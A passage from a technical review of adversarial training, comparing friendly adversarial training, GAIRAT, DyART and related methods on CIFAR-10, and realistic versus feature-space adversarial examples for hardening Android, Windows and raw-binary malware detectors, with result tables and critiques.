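They illustrated the problem with two classes of CIFAR-10, birds and deer. They trained an eight-layer network on unaltered images, attacked it, and plotted the output of its seventh layer in two dimensions. The unaltered birds and deer formed separate groups. After 20 steps of PGD, the groups overlapped heavily. When PGD stopped at the first misclassification, they stayed mostly apart. The sixth and eighth layers showed the same pattern, as did a larger network trained on all ten classes.

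These plots are weaker evidence than they look. The seventh layer feeds directly into the last one, so an image classified as a deer with high confidence must already have seventh-layer features like those of a deer. The overlap therefore shows little more than the high confidence itself. The network in the two-class test also had not yet been trained on adversarial examples, and PGD can push images furthest at that stage. The plots don't show whether the overlap persists during training or lowers accuracy, which the training experiments have to test.

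A large enough network might learn to separate the mixed images, since a slightly altered bird still looks like a bird. But even networks that easily memorise ordinary images can lack the capacity to fit adversarial ones. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by much of the same team, reports that networks as large as ResNet-50 still made errors on adversarial training images after 100 passes through the data. When the team doubled the usual perturbation bound from 8 to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the smaller ResNet-18 struggled to fit even the unaltered training images.

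Experiments with large bounds give the clearest evidence that worst-case examples can ruin training. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with bounds from 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tested every network at the usual 8/255, about 0.031. The robust accuracy of standard adversarial training fell sharply above a bound of about 0.06. FAT kept working at larger bounds, although the version with three extra steps also began to decline above 0.09. This difference is expected from the stopping rules, because a larger bound raises the loss of full PGD examples much more than that of early-stopped ones. Neither method was very robust to an attack on the score margin when the training bound exceeded 0.075.

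### Accuracy and robustness of FAT

Zhang and colleagues applied early stopping to standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART. MART puts extra weight on images the model tends to get wrong. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, all tested at a bound of about 8/255. The C&W column gives results for PGD run on Carlini and Wagner's score margin instead of cross-entropy.

| Training method | Training bound | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under C&W |
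|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| FAT for TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| FAT for TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |
| MART | 8/255 | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
| FAT for MART | 8/255 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
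| FAT for MART | 16/255 | 84.39% | 59.13% | 52.85% |

At the same training bound, early stopping raised clean accuracy by 1.7 to 2.8 points. Robust accuracy changed by less than a point in either direction under PGD and fell by at most 1.4 points under C&W. These results match the paper's central claim of better clean accuracy with competitive robustness. They do not show that friendly examples make a network harder to fool, which is the stronger claim the title suggests.

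The rows with a doubled training bound show some extra robustness. Plain FAT gained four points over standard training under PGD, with almost the same clean accuracy. However, that comparison changes both the bound and the stopping rule. With TRADES and MART, FAT gained less than a point under PGD and lost slightly under C&W. The standard-training figures also come from an earlier paper, whose test settings Zhang and colleagues copied, so small differences may reflect details of training.

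A separate experiment varied τ from 0 to 10 on two smaller networks, with five runs for each value. As τ rose, clean accuracy fell, while robust accuracy improved at first and levelled off above about τ = 2. Stopping exactly at the boundary therefore gave the least robust networks, and full PGD added little over a couple of extra steps. This result favours examples somewhat past the boundary over those barely across it.

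### Easy examples first

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues started τ at 0 and raised it by one at the 50th and 90th of 120 passes through the data. They compare this to curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before harder ones. FAT has a curriculum even when τ is fixed, because fooling the network takes more steps as it becomes more robust.

Yisen Wang and colleagues had studied the timing directly in 2019. They measured how well each search for an adversarial example had converged by using the gradient to estimate how much the loss could still rise within the allowed region. Well-converged examples improved robustness late in training, but early on they were unnecessary and could do harm. Their method, dynamic adversarial training, therefore requires better convergence as training proceeds. In the figures that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, it reached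 48.70% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 2.9 points above standard training, but its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower. An older curriculum, which increased the number of PGD steps on a schedule, gained only 0.3 points under the same attack and lost almost ten points of clean accuracy.

Convergence is different from confidence, because a search can converge on an example that the model still classifies correctly, or may be far past the decision boundary before it converges. Wang's results support starting training with easy examples, but they also support a thorough search at the end, which is closer to the worst-case view than to FAT.

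### Maximising the distance to the boundary

There is a more principled reason to train at the boundary if the defender's goal is to keep the boundary far from every input. Let $R$ be the distance from an input to the nearest boundary point $\hat{x}$. This distance is also known as a margin, but it is a length in the input space and differs from the score margin $m$. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that

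$$\nabla_\theta R = -\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, m(\hat{x},\theta)}{\lVert\nabla_x\, m(\hat{x},\theta)\rVert_q}$$

where $q$ depends on how the defender measures distance (for the largest change to any pixel, $q = 1$). To increase the distance, the defender lowers the score margin at the nearest boundary point. The formula does for distance what Danskin's theorem does for worst-case loss, and it selects the examples with the lowest confidence. But it needs a score that varies smoothly with the input. With binary features, the input jumps from one side of the boundary to the other, so the formula does not carry over directly to malware.

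Ding and colleagues had used the same idea in 2020 in max-margin adversarial training (MMA). As Xu and colleagues describe it, MMA minimises the average cross-entropy at the closest adversarial examples. Ding and colleagues derived a similar gradient but treated the denominator as a constant, so MMA's training steps did not follow that gradient exactly.

Xu and colleagues also examined how standard adversarial training changes these distances. They ran a single training step on a batch of images in each of two partly trained networks and calculated whether the boundary moved toward or away from each image. Among the most vulnerable images, those within 8/255 of the boundary, it moved closer to about 29%, even though the step had trained on those images. Their method, DyART, trains on approximate boundary points and gives priority to the images with the smallest distances. On the network that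 had seen only unaltered images, DyART cut that share from 29.2% to 15.3%.

### Reweighting images by distance

GAIRAT, the method of *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, also concentrates on images near the boundary, but in a different way. It runs full PGD on every image and counts the number of steps κ for which the model stays right. The loss on the resulting example then gets the weight

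$$\omega = \frac{1+\tanh\left(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

before rescaling within the batch. With $K = 10$ and λ = 0, the weight is almost 1 for an image that the model already gets wrong, 0.5 for one that lasts five steps, and 0.00005 for one that lasts all ten. The argument is again about capacity: the network should not spend its effort on images that are already safe.

Researchers often discuss GAIRAT together with FAT, but GAIRAT does not train on low-confidence examples. It gives the most weight to images near the boundary. PGD flips such an image in a step or two and then uses its remaining steps to push it further, so the largest weights tend to fall on high-confidence examples. A failure of GAIRAT would therefore be little evidence about whether stopping early helps.

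In the first results, GAIRAT had 57.81% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at the best point in training, compared with 51.96% for standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was only 1.2 points lower.

### Stronger test attacks

All of these gains depend on the attack used to measure them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, the test behind RobustBench. It combines two improved forms of PGD with different losses, a minimum-distance attack, and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. They applied it to 49 published models whose defences use no randomness. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than ten points below the figure the original paper reported.

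Under the improved PGD attack on cross-entropy, the CIFAR-10 model from the MMA paper kept 50.12% accuracy, compared with 44.75% for the model from Mądry's group. Under the full AutoAttack, the MMA model kept 41.44%, less than the older model's 44.04%. On handwritten digits, MMA stayed ahead, at 91.40% to 88.50%. The CIFAR-10 comparison is uneven because the networks differed, but Xu and colleagues later used both methods to train the same type of network and found a wider gap, with 44.02% for MMA and 53.20% for standard adversarial training.

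*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested FAT and GAIRAT under the same conditions as standard training. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results on a wide network, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under 100-step PGD | Under C&W | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.80% | 49.43% | 53.38% | 48.46% |
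| FAT | 89.70% | 48.79% | 52.39% | 47.48% |
| GAIRAT | 86.30% | 58.74% | 45.57% | 40.30% |

FAT largely holds up under the tougher test. It gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.0 point under AutoAttack. On the smaller ResNet-18, it gained 3.1 points and again lost 1.0, a loss not much larger than the variation between runs. FAT seems to trade some robustness for a larger gain in clean accuracy. This falls a little short of the original claim that robustness does not reduce clean accuracy, since the networks with better clean accuracy were slightly easier to fool.

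FAT's loss of robustness relative to standard adversarial training may be larger when each method is judged by its most robust network. Standard adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, and the original FAT paper compared only the final networks. The GAIRAT paper also compared the most robust network from each run, using PGD with 40 steps and five random starts. Standard training had 51.28% robust accuracy and FAT had 46.14% in that comparison, though the two were nearly equal at the end of training. These FAT runs let τ rise to 6, so they went further past the boundary than the original method did.

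GAIRAT beat standard training by nine points under PGD but trailed it by eight under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues found a larger deficit, 38.16% compared with 53.20%.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, exposed the weakness by multiplying the network's scores by ten while computing the PGD attack, which alters the gradient that PGD follows. This reduced GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 53.76% to 43.89%, but made the attack less effective against standard training and FAT. They explain the GAIRAT result as gradient masking, in which a defence deprives an attack of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Running ordinary PGD for more steps had not revealed the problem.

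Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to how GAIRAT measures distance. PGD can get stuck, so an image may withstand all ten steps and still be easy to fool in another way. In one case, ordinary PGD had still not succeeded after 50 steps, while a version with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded at the 15th. GAIRAT would give such an image almost no weight. When Wang and colleagues based the weights on the difference between class probabilities, AutoAttack accuracy on the wide network recovered to 47.10%, still slightly below standard training. Applied to TRADES, their weighting reached 53.90%, half a point above TRADES alone, but in tests by Xu and colleagues it scored four points below TRADES. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method does not defend equally well against all attacks.

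Both methods look better on the public leaderboard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists FAT at 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES on a network of the same size. The FAT entry is probably one of the combined versions, since plain FAT used a slightly different network. GAIRAT has 59.64% robust accuracy, almost the same as the method it builds on, which has 59.53%. The listed GAIRAT model was trained with 500,000 extra images and also on C&W examples, so its score does not contradict the poor results for plain GAIRAT. Another early-stopping method, which Sitawarin and colleagues developed independently of FAT, has 86.84% clean and 50.72% robust accuracy.

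DyART is the best evidence that training at the boundary can work under a strong test. Against AutoAttack at the usual bound, Xu and colleagues measured accuracies of 54.69% for DyART, 54.28% for TRADES and 53.20% for standard training. DyART's clean accuracy was almost equal to that of standard training. At larger test bounds, TRADES did slightly better than DyART. DyART differs from MMA in how it computes the gradient, and it also favours the most vulnerable images and trains on unaltered ones. The wide gap between DyART's and MMA's results suggests that these choices matter at least as much as training at the boundary.

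### Clean accuracy in recent models

Larger networks and extra training images have since improved the clean accuracy of robust models, so there is less need for FAT, whose main benefit is two or three points of clean accuracy. According to *VanillaBench*, the most recent robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models than early ones did, though the gap remains substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues list an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy, about one point above the leading robust model.

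Extra data has not removed the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With additional images from generative models, DyART reached 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. Another 2023 model with the same network design, also trained on generated images, reached 92.44% and 67.31%. The two may have used different amounts of data, but the pattern resembles the one for FAT, with DyART slightly more accurate on clean images and somewhat less robust.

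## The case for training on examples a real attacker could produce

Adversarial training on malware usually alters a list of a program's features, whereas a real attacker has to alter the program itself and keep it working. Some security researchers therefore want defenders to train on realizable examples, which correspond to working programs. They care more about whether an example is realizable than about how confidently it fools the model.

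### From features back to a program

A detector computes features from a program, and there is no general way to reverse this step. Several programs can share one feature vector, and many vectors match no working program. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem and gives as an example an attack that changes an app's GPS feature from 1 to 0. The detector will read the feature as 1 again unless the attacker also removes the code that uses the GPS, and removing it may break malware that tracks its victims.

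A feature-space attack edits only the feature vector, while a problem-space attack edits the program, and the detector then computes the new features.

Adding features is usually safer than removing them, but new code can bring other features with it. Features also depend on one another. In network traffic, for example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the average bytes per connection. PGD does not enforce such rules unless someone builds them in. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of its PGD examples for botnet traffic and Windows malware satisfied rules of this kind.

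Passing is necessary but not sufficient. In 2020 Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for a realistic attack, which McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, also use:

- The attacker can make each change to a real program.
- The program keeps its original malicious behaviour.
- The program looks realistic to a person who inspects it.
- The changes survive any processing that the defender applies before classification.

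Defenders have an easier task than attackers, because they need only the feature vectors that realistic changes would produce. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) hardened a detector that reads reports of a program's behaviour by altering the reports directly, since altering the programs would have taken about seven years on the equipment available. Where defenders can't take this shortcut, realistic examples take much longer to make than unrealistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 0.002 seconds to make a PGD example for Windows malware and 45.3 seconds to make a working program.

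### Why unrealistic examples could be enough

In principle, training on impossible inputs can protect a model against possible ones. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of feature vectors that the training attack may produce from a malware sample, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set that an attacker can reach with working programs. If $\mathcal{R}$ lies entirely inside $\mathcal{F}$, then

$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal{R}} L(\theta,x',y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in\mathcal{F}} L(\theta,x',y)$$

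A model with a low worst-case loss over $\mathcal{F}$ therefore has a low loss on every program the attacker can make.

The argument fails if real attacks reach outside $\mathcal{F}$. If a defender trains against changes to any ten features and an attacker adds ordinary code that introduces forty, the resulting program is outside the training bound, so the inequality doesn't apply to it. The usual conditions on search and capacity also apply, and a small model may waste capacity on inputs that could never occur.

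### Text, botnet traffic and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared training on realistic and unrealistic adversarial examples in three domains. For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model. Their unrealistic attack misspelled words, while their realistic attack, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. For botnet traffic, they trained a neural network on examples from PGD or from FENCE, an attack that respects the rules of network traffic. For Windows malware, they retrained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on PGD examples or on working programs produced by the AIMED attack. The table gives robust accuracy in some of their tests.

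| Task and test attack | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris), FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut), FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
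| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Most of these tests favour the realistic examples, because the same attack produced both the training examples and the test examples. The PWWS rows are fairer because neither model had trained on PWWS, though it replaces words with synonyms, as TextFooler does. Training on TextFooler examples still gave much more protection against PWWS than training on misspellings did.

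The botnet result is evidence against strictly requiring realizable examples. PGD training gave complete protection even though its examples broke the rules that network traffic must follow. These examples were also low-confidence, because the team stopped PGD at the first misclassification, as in friendly adversarial training. PGD training also reduced clean performance less than training on realistic examples from FENCE did. On Virut, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks malicious inputs above benign ones, fell from 79.96% to 78.75% with PGD and to 71.91% with FENCE. The test may have been easy, since FENCE made large changes to only two features.

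In the Windows malware comparison, the training examples differed in more than realism. A random forest has no gradients for PGD to follow, so the team made the PGD examples on a neural network and retrained the forest on 1,500 of them. Raising the number to 6,000 made no difference. Another feature-space attack produced examples that satisfied every rule the team had identified for Windows programs, but training on them left robust accuracy at 75.75%, so broken rules alone do not explain why training on feature-space examples failed.

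Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the direction and size of the changes. On Windows malware, PGD and AIMED moved inputs in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.39 (1 means the same direction), and AIMED moved them about two thousand times as far. A looser bound would not have closed the gap in distance, because PGD's largest changes stopped growing once the bound reached 0.1.

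The explanation fits the other domains less well. On Neris, FENCE moved inputs four times as far as PGD did, yet PGD training gave full protection. On text, training on misspellings gave only partial protection, even though the two attacks moved examples in similar directions and by similar distances. The similar directions are unsurprising, because the team measured them in the model's last hidden layer, where a successful attack has to move an example towards the wrong class. The spread of the examples may matter more. For positive film reviews, TextFooler's examples were 72% more dispersed than the misspelled ones.

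### When retraining lowers robustness

Berger and colleagues found that retraining an Android detector on feature-space examples sometimes made it easier to fool. They retrained a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network with two hidden layers of 160 units, both of which use the Drebin features. A third detector, MaMaDroid, used a random forest and features that describe how control passes between parts of an app.

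Each round of retraining added altered versions of 40 malicious apps to the training data. One feature-space attack, coordinate greedy, looks for small changes that lower the malware score. The other adds random noise until the detector misclassifies the app. The table gives the share of 100 altered test apps that each detector still caught.

| Detector and realistic test attack | No retraining | Coordinate greedy | Random noise | Same attack as the test |
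|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, code | 65% | 80% | 69% | 90% |
| SVM, permissions | 42% | 53% | 55% | 88% |
| Neural network, code | 77% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Neural network, permissions | 61% | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| MaMaDroid, code structure | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Coordinate greedy lowered the neural network's detection rate by 11 points on the permissions attack and by 8 points on a randomised version of that attack. Each point represents one app, and the original network's detection rates differ by up to three points between two parts of the paper. These two losses look real, but the smaller ones could be due to chance.

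However, lack of realism may not be the cause, because retraining the same network on the realistic code attack also lowered its detection of the permissions attack by 7 points. A detector can lose robustness when its training examples come from a different attack than the test, even if both attacks produce working apps. In other cases, realistic training carried over well. After the SVM was retrained on the code attack, its detection of the permissions attack rose by 33 points.

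MaMaDroid is the clearest example of real attacks lying outside the training set. The realistic attack moves value from some features to others in a pattern that depends on the app's structure. Neither feature-space attack imitates this pattern, and training on their examples gave no protection against the realistic attack. None of the retraining noticeably harmed the three detectors' performance on unaltered apps.

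### Broken programs as training data

Some malware detectors read a program's raw bytes, where changing a single byte can stop the program from running. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) trained one such detector, the neural network MalConv, to resist three attacks that preserve a program's behaviour. Two of them, IPR and Disp, alter the code, and the third, Kreuk, adds data that never runs. One pass through the training data took between one and ten days, even with the work spread over more than 140 parallel processes.

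Lucas and colleagues also tried Greedy, a method that takes less compute. It changes the bytes that most influence the classification, even if the program stops working. Training on these broken programs reduced the success rate of the Disp attack by 26 points, IPR by 16 and Kreuk by 36. But it also reduced detection of unmodified malware from 96% to 86%, measured at a threshold that flags 0.1% of benign programs. They suggest that the broken programs differed too much from real ones, and they recommend training on examples produced by the attacks instead.

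Training on realistic examples was also not enough when the changes were random. Training with random behaviour-preserving changes reduced the Disp attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%, whereas training with changes chosen to raise the model's loss reduced it to 13%. Random IPR changes gave no protection against the IPR attack.

Training on Disp examples from even a single pass over each program cut Disp's success rate from 90% to 30%, although the test attacks could make up to 200 passes. Training on examples from ten passes cut it to 9%. Lucas and colleagues conclude that similarity to the attacks a defender expects matters more than using the most effective version of each attack. This experiment comes closer than the others to separating realism from the strength of the search, but it does not isolate confidence, because extra passes can also turn failed attacks into successful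 ones.

A 2024 follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, overturned the finding that training on broken programs lowers clean accuracy. It introduced GreedyBlock, which groups the altered bytes into continuous blocks to resemble the Disp and Kreuk attacks more closely. The table compares attack success rates against the most robust model from each method. For Disp and Kreuk, it gives the highest rate across three limits on the size of the change.

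| Training examples | IPR | Disp | Kreuk | Clean detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Disp | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% |
| All three realistic attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% |

GreedyBlock also took about one-sixteenth as much computing time as training on all three attacks. Its examples did not have to work as programs. They were also not high-confidence examples, because the algorithm stopped altering them once they crossed the detection threshold.

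The comparison favors GreedyBlock. It altered one program per batch instead of half of them, trained for up to three passes through the data, and added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Realistic training might have benefited from the same changes. The team also trained 375 GreedyBlock models and reported the most robust one, which they選 selected using attacks on the same 100 malicious programs used for its final score. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that training examples must be working programs, since it may be enough for their changes to resemble those that real attacks make.

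### Variety among realizable examples

Two attacks that both produce working programs can differ greatly in how useful they are for training. McFadden and colleagues compared REPLICANT, an attack that learns by trial and error which changes to make, with APG, an older attack that Pierazzi and colleagues introduced alongside their four conditions. Both attacks could make the same changes to Android apps and had full access to the detector. In each of 15 rounds, the team attacked the current detector, added the successful examples to its training data and retrained it. The table shows how often each attack then succeeded.

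| Detector | REPLICANT attack, after training on REPLICANT | REPLICANT attack, after training on APG | APG attack, after training on REPLICANT | APG attack, after training on APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 9.8% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM, a hardened SVM | 8.9% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
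| HCC | 18.2% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 35.6% |

On average, training on REPLICANT kept the success rates of both attacks below 17%, while training on APG left detectors more than six times as vulnerable to REPLICANT as training on REPLICANT did. Results varied widely between detectors. HCC, a neural network, still let through about half of the APG attacks after either kind of training, and APG training gave the plain SVM no useful protection even against APG.

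McFadden and colleagues credit the variety of REPLICANT's examples. APG always picks the change that helps most at each step, so it keeps reusing a small set. REPLICANT tries many sequences of changes while it learns, and the defender trains on every successful one. This probably gives the defender more examples as well as more varied ones, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The more robust detectors did worse in the first month of testing, when the mean F1 score was 80.4% without hardening, 77.3% after APG training and 74.8% after REPLICANT training. Over three years, as apps changed and every detector got much worse, the order reversed, with time-averaged F1 scores of 26.7% without hardening, 27.8% with APG and 29.5% with REPLICANT.

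### Attacks beyond the training limits

Almost all of the protection from training on REPLICANT depended on knowing which changes the attacker could make. McFadden and colleagues also trained detectors with only half of the available changes. When the attacker had the same half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on it. When the attacker had every change, it succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 96.1% against detectors trained on APG.

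Routine updates can also reduce robustness. Detectors trained on REPLICANT blocked nearly all attacks from a version of REPLICANT that had learned on the original, unhardened models. After the detectors received monthly updates with new apps but no adversarial examples, the attacks' average success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding one round of adversarial examples to each update lowered the rate to 0.6%. These attackers did not adapt to the updated detectors, so a real attacker would probably succeed more often.

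Google's Magika, a neural network that identifies file types so that Gmail can send attachments to the right malware scanner, has a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial training as a baseline defence, with limits of 5, 10 and 15 altered bytes. Higher limits made the model more robust, but attacks that exceeded the training limit almost always succeeded. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% without this training to 97% with the 10-byte limit and below 90% with the 15-byte limit. The team did not pursue the method further.

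A limit of 15 altered bytes makes little sense as a description of an attacker. Nasr and colleagues point out that malware with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it works, and that the changes don't need to be hard to see.

Lucas and colleagues found the opposite pattern on raw bytes, where training with changes of up to 1% of a program's size also protected against changes of up to 5%. Several differences could explain the discrepancy. Magika takes only 1,536 bytes of each file as input, so 15 bytes are about 1% of its input, and it classifies files into 113 types instead of two. Nasr and colleagues generated their training examples against the public version of Magika rather than the model they were training, so their procedure shared the main weakness of adversarial retraining.

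The two teams agree that large changes harm training. When Lucas and colleagues trained on Kreuk examples, which are working programs, with limits of up to 5%, clean detection fell from 96% to 17%. Evidently, examples can damage training even when they are working programs.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the training procedure. Unrealistic examples did best on botnet traffic and raw bytes, where the teams generated fresh examples against a neural network throughout training. They did worst with two random forests, which the teams retrained on examples from a few attacks. But realistic examples worked well on the same forests with the same retraining, so the procedure cannot fully explain the disagreement.

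Those realistic examples had an advantage because they came from the test attack itself or a similar one. To measure the value of realism, a study would have to test both kinds of training against a realistic attack unlike those used in either. The PWWS and REPLICANT experiments partly do this, and they suggest that training on varied examples protects against more attacks than training on narrow ones.

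*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested whether training detectors on one type of attack protects them against another. Training on PGD, which makes small changes to every pixel of the detector's input, did not consistently protect against MalGuise, which makes a few changes to a program while preserving its structure. Raising the PGD bound from 2/255 to 8/255, which would normally produce higher-confidence examples, did not reliably help. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. A defender who trains only on realistic examples may therefore remain exposed to feature-space attacks, though this matters only if an attacker can turn those attacks into working programs.

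## The Android malware experiments comparing PGD with JSMA

Most studies of realistic training changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell what effect confidence had. Bostani and colleagues compared PGD with JSMA more directly, keeping the apps, features, model type and perturbation bound the same in each comparison and changing only the attack that produced the training examples.

The team posted the paper in December 2024 and a revised version in November 2025. Earlier malware studies had mostly hardened a single type of model, usually a neural network, so nobody knew how far their conclusions applied to other models or features. The team's framework, Rubik, therefore varies the data, the features, the model and the settings of adversarial training.

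### Apps and features

The experiments used two collections of Android apps. DREBIN20 has 135,708 benign and 15,765 malicious apps from 2016 to 2018, and APIGraph has 290,505 benign and 32,089 malicious apps from 2012 to 2018. The labels in both come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Both collections label an app benign if no program flagged it. DREBIN20 labels an app malicious if at least four programs flagged it, while APIGraph requires at least fifteen and so leaves out more doubtful cases.

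About a tenth of the apps in each collection are malicious, which is close to the real-world proportion. The team trained on 67% of the apps and tested on the other 33%, setting aside a tenth of the training apps to check progress.

They described every app with two sets of binary features. The first set, DREBIN (also the name of an older collection of apps), has about 1.5 million features, of which they kept the 10,000 that best distinguish malware from benign apps. This set is sparse, meaning a typical app has very few of the features. The second set comes from RAMDA, a detector designed to resist adversarial examples, and is dense, with only 379 features.

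The same perturbation bound allows an attack to change a much larger share of the features in RAMDA than in DREBIN. A bound of 100 lets an attack change 1% of the DREBIN features but 26% of the RAMDA features.

### Three types of model

The deep network is a multilayer perceptron based on a design from earlier work on malware. The linear SVM adds up a fixed weight for each feature an app has. Bostani and colleagues implemented it as a single-layer neural network, which gave them full control over training, and checked the result against a standard SVM program.

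The third model is a soft decision tree with at most five levels. At every split, it sends each app down both branches with different probabilities, so its output changes gradually and both PGD and JSMA can run on it. An ordinary tree sends each app down only one branch, so a small change to a feature has either no effect or an abrupt one, and the attacks have no gradient to follow.

### Attacks for training and for testing

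For the main experiment, the team hardened each model with PGD or JSMA at 20 bounds, from 5 to 100 in steps of 5. They set the adversarial fraction to 50%, so the attack altered half of the malware in each training batch. Only a tenth of the apps are malicious, so this is about one training input in twenty.

The experiment needed 480 detectors to cover two collections, two feature sets, three models, 20 bounds and two attacks. Other experiments brought the total to more than a thousand, and the work took over six months. Training one detector took between 4 and 140 hours. Testing every combination of settings would have required 26,880 detectors, so the team varied one or two settings at a time and held the others constant. They also fixed the random seeds instead of repeating each run.

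The team tested every detector with two attacks that produce working apps, neither of which was PGD or JSMA. This avoids a problem in several of the earlier comparisons, where one side had trained on the attack used in the test.

PK-Greedy is an attack with full knowledge of the detector. It comes from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), where Pierazzi and colleagues also set out their four conditions for a realistic attack. PK-Greedy finds the features that most strongly make an app look benign to the detector, then searches for changes to the app that add them, taking the most effective change at each step.

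EvadeDroid requires no knowledge of the detector's internals and uses only the label, malware or benign, that the detector returns for each submitted app. *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (Bostani, 2025) describes it as an attack for realistic conditions, since commercial detectors usually return only a label. EvadeDroid inserts code based on existing programs, which makes the altered app look plausible, and is designed to succeed with few queries.

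The team attacked 1,000 malicious apps, drawn at random from the test malware that a detector had classified correctly. The test attack always had the same bound as the training attack, so a detector trained at ε = 50 faced attackers who could change 50 features. This makes the comparison between PGD and JSMA fair at any one bound, but comparisons between bounds are harder to interpret because a larger bound lets both the training attack and the test attack change more features.

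### Measuring the gain

A detector can withstand an attack simply because the attack is weak. If an attacker may change only five features, many malicious apps will still look malicious even to a detector without adversarial training. Bostani and colleagues therefore subtract the original detector's robust accuracy $R_v$ from the hardened detector's robust accuracy $R_h$, both measured under the same attack with the same bound. They also calculate a relative gain:

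$$R_{\text{AT}} = R_h - R_v \qquad\qquad R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v}\times 100$$

If adversarial training raises robust accuracy from 40% to 70%, the gain is 30 percentage points. The original detector could have gained at most 60 points, so the relative gain is 50%. Going from 90% to 95% is a gain of only 5 points, but the relative gain is also 50%, because the most it could have gained was 10 points. Both measures are negative if training makes the detector easier to fool.

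Relative gain is useful for comparing detectors that started with different robust accuracy, such as the same network using DREBIN features and RAMDA features. In any single comparison of PGD and JSMA, both hardened detectors come from the same original, so the one with higher robust accuracy also has the higher relative gain.

### Half of the comparisons

On DREBIN20, training with JSMA gave more robustness than training with PGD in 120 of 240 tests. Bostani and colleagues describe these as 240 models, but they trained 120 pairs of detectors, one for each combination of two feature sets, three models and 20 bounds, and tested each pair against two attacks.

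If high-confidence examples were reliably better to train on, PGD should have won most of these cases. But a count of wins ignores their size, so a lead of half a point counts the same as a lead of 50 points. The 240 cases also aren't independent, since they include the same model at neighbouring bounds and the same detectors under two attacks. An even split could mean either that the choice of attack rarely matters or that it matters a great deal but favours PGD for some models and JSMA for others.

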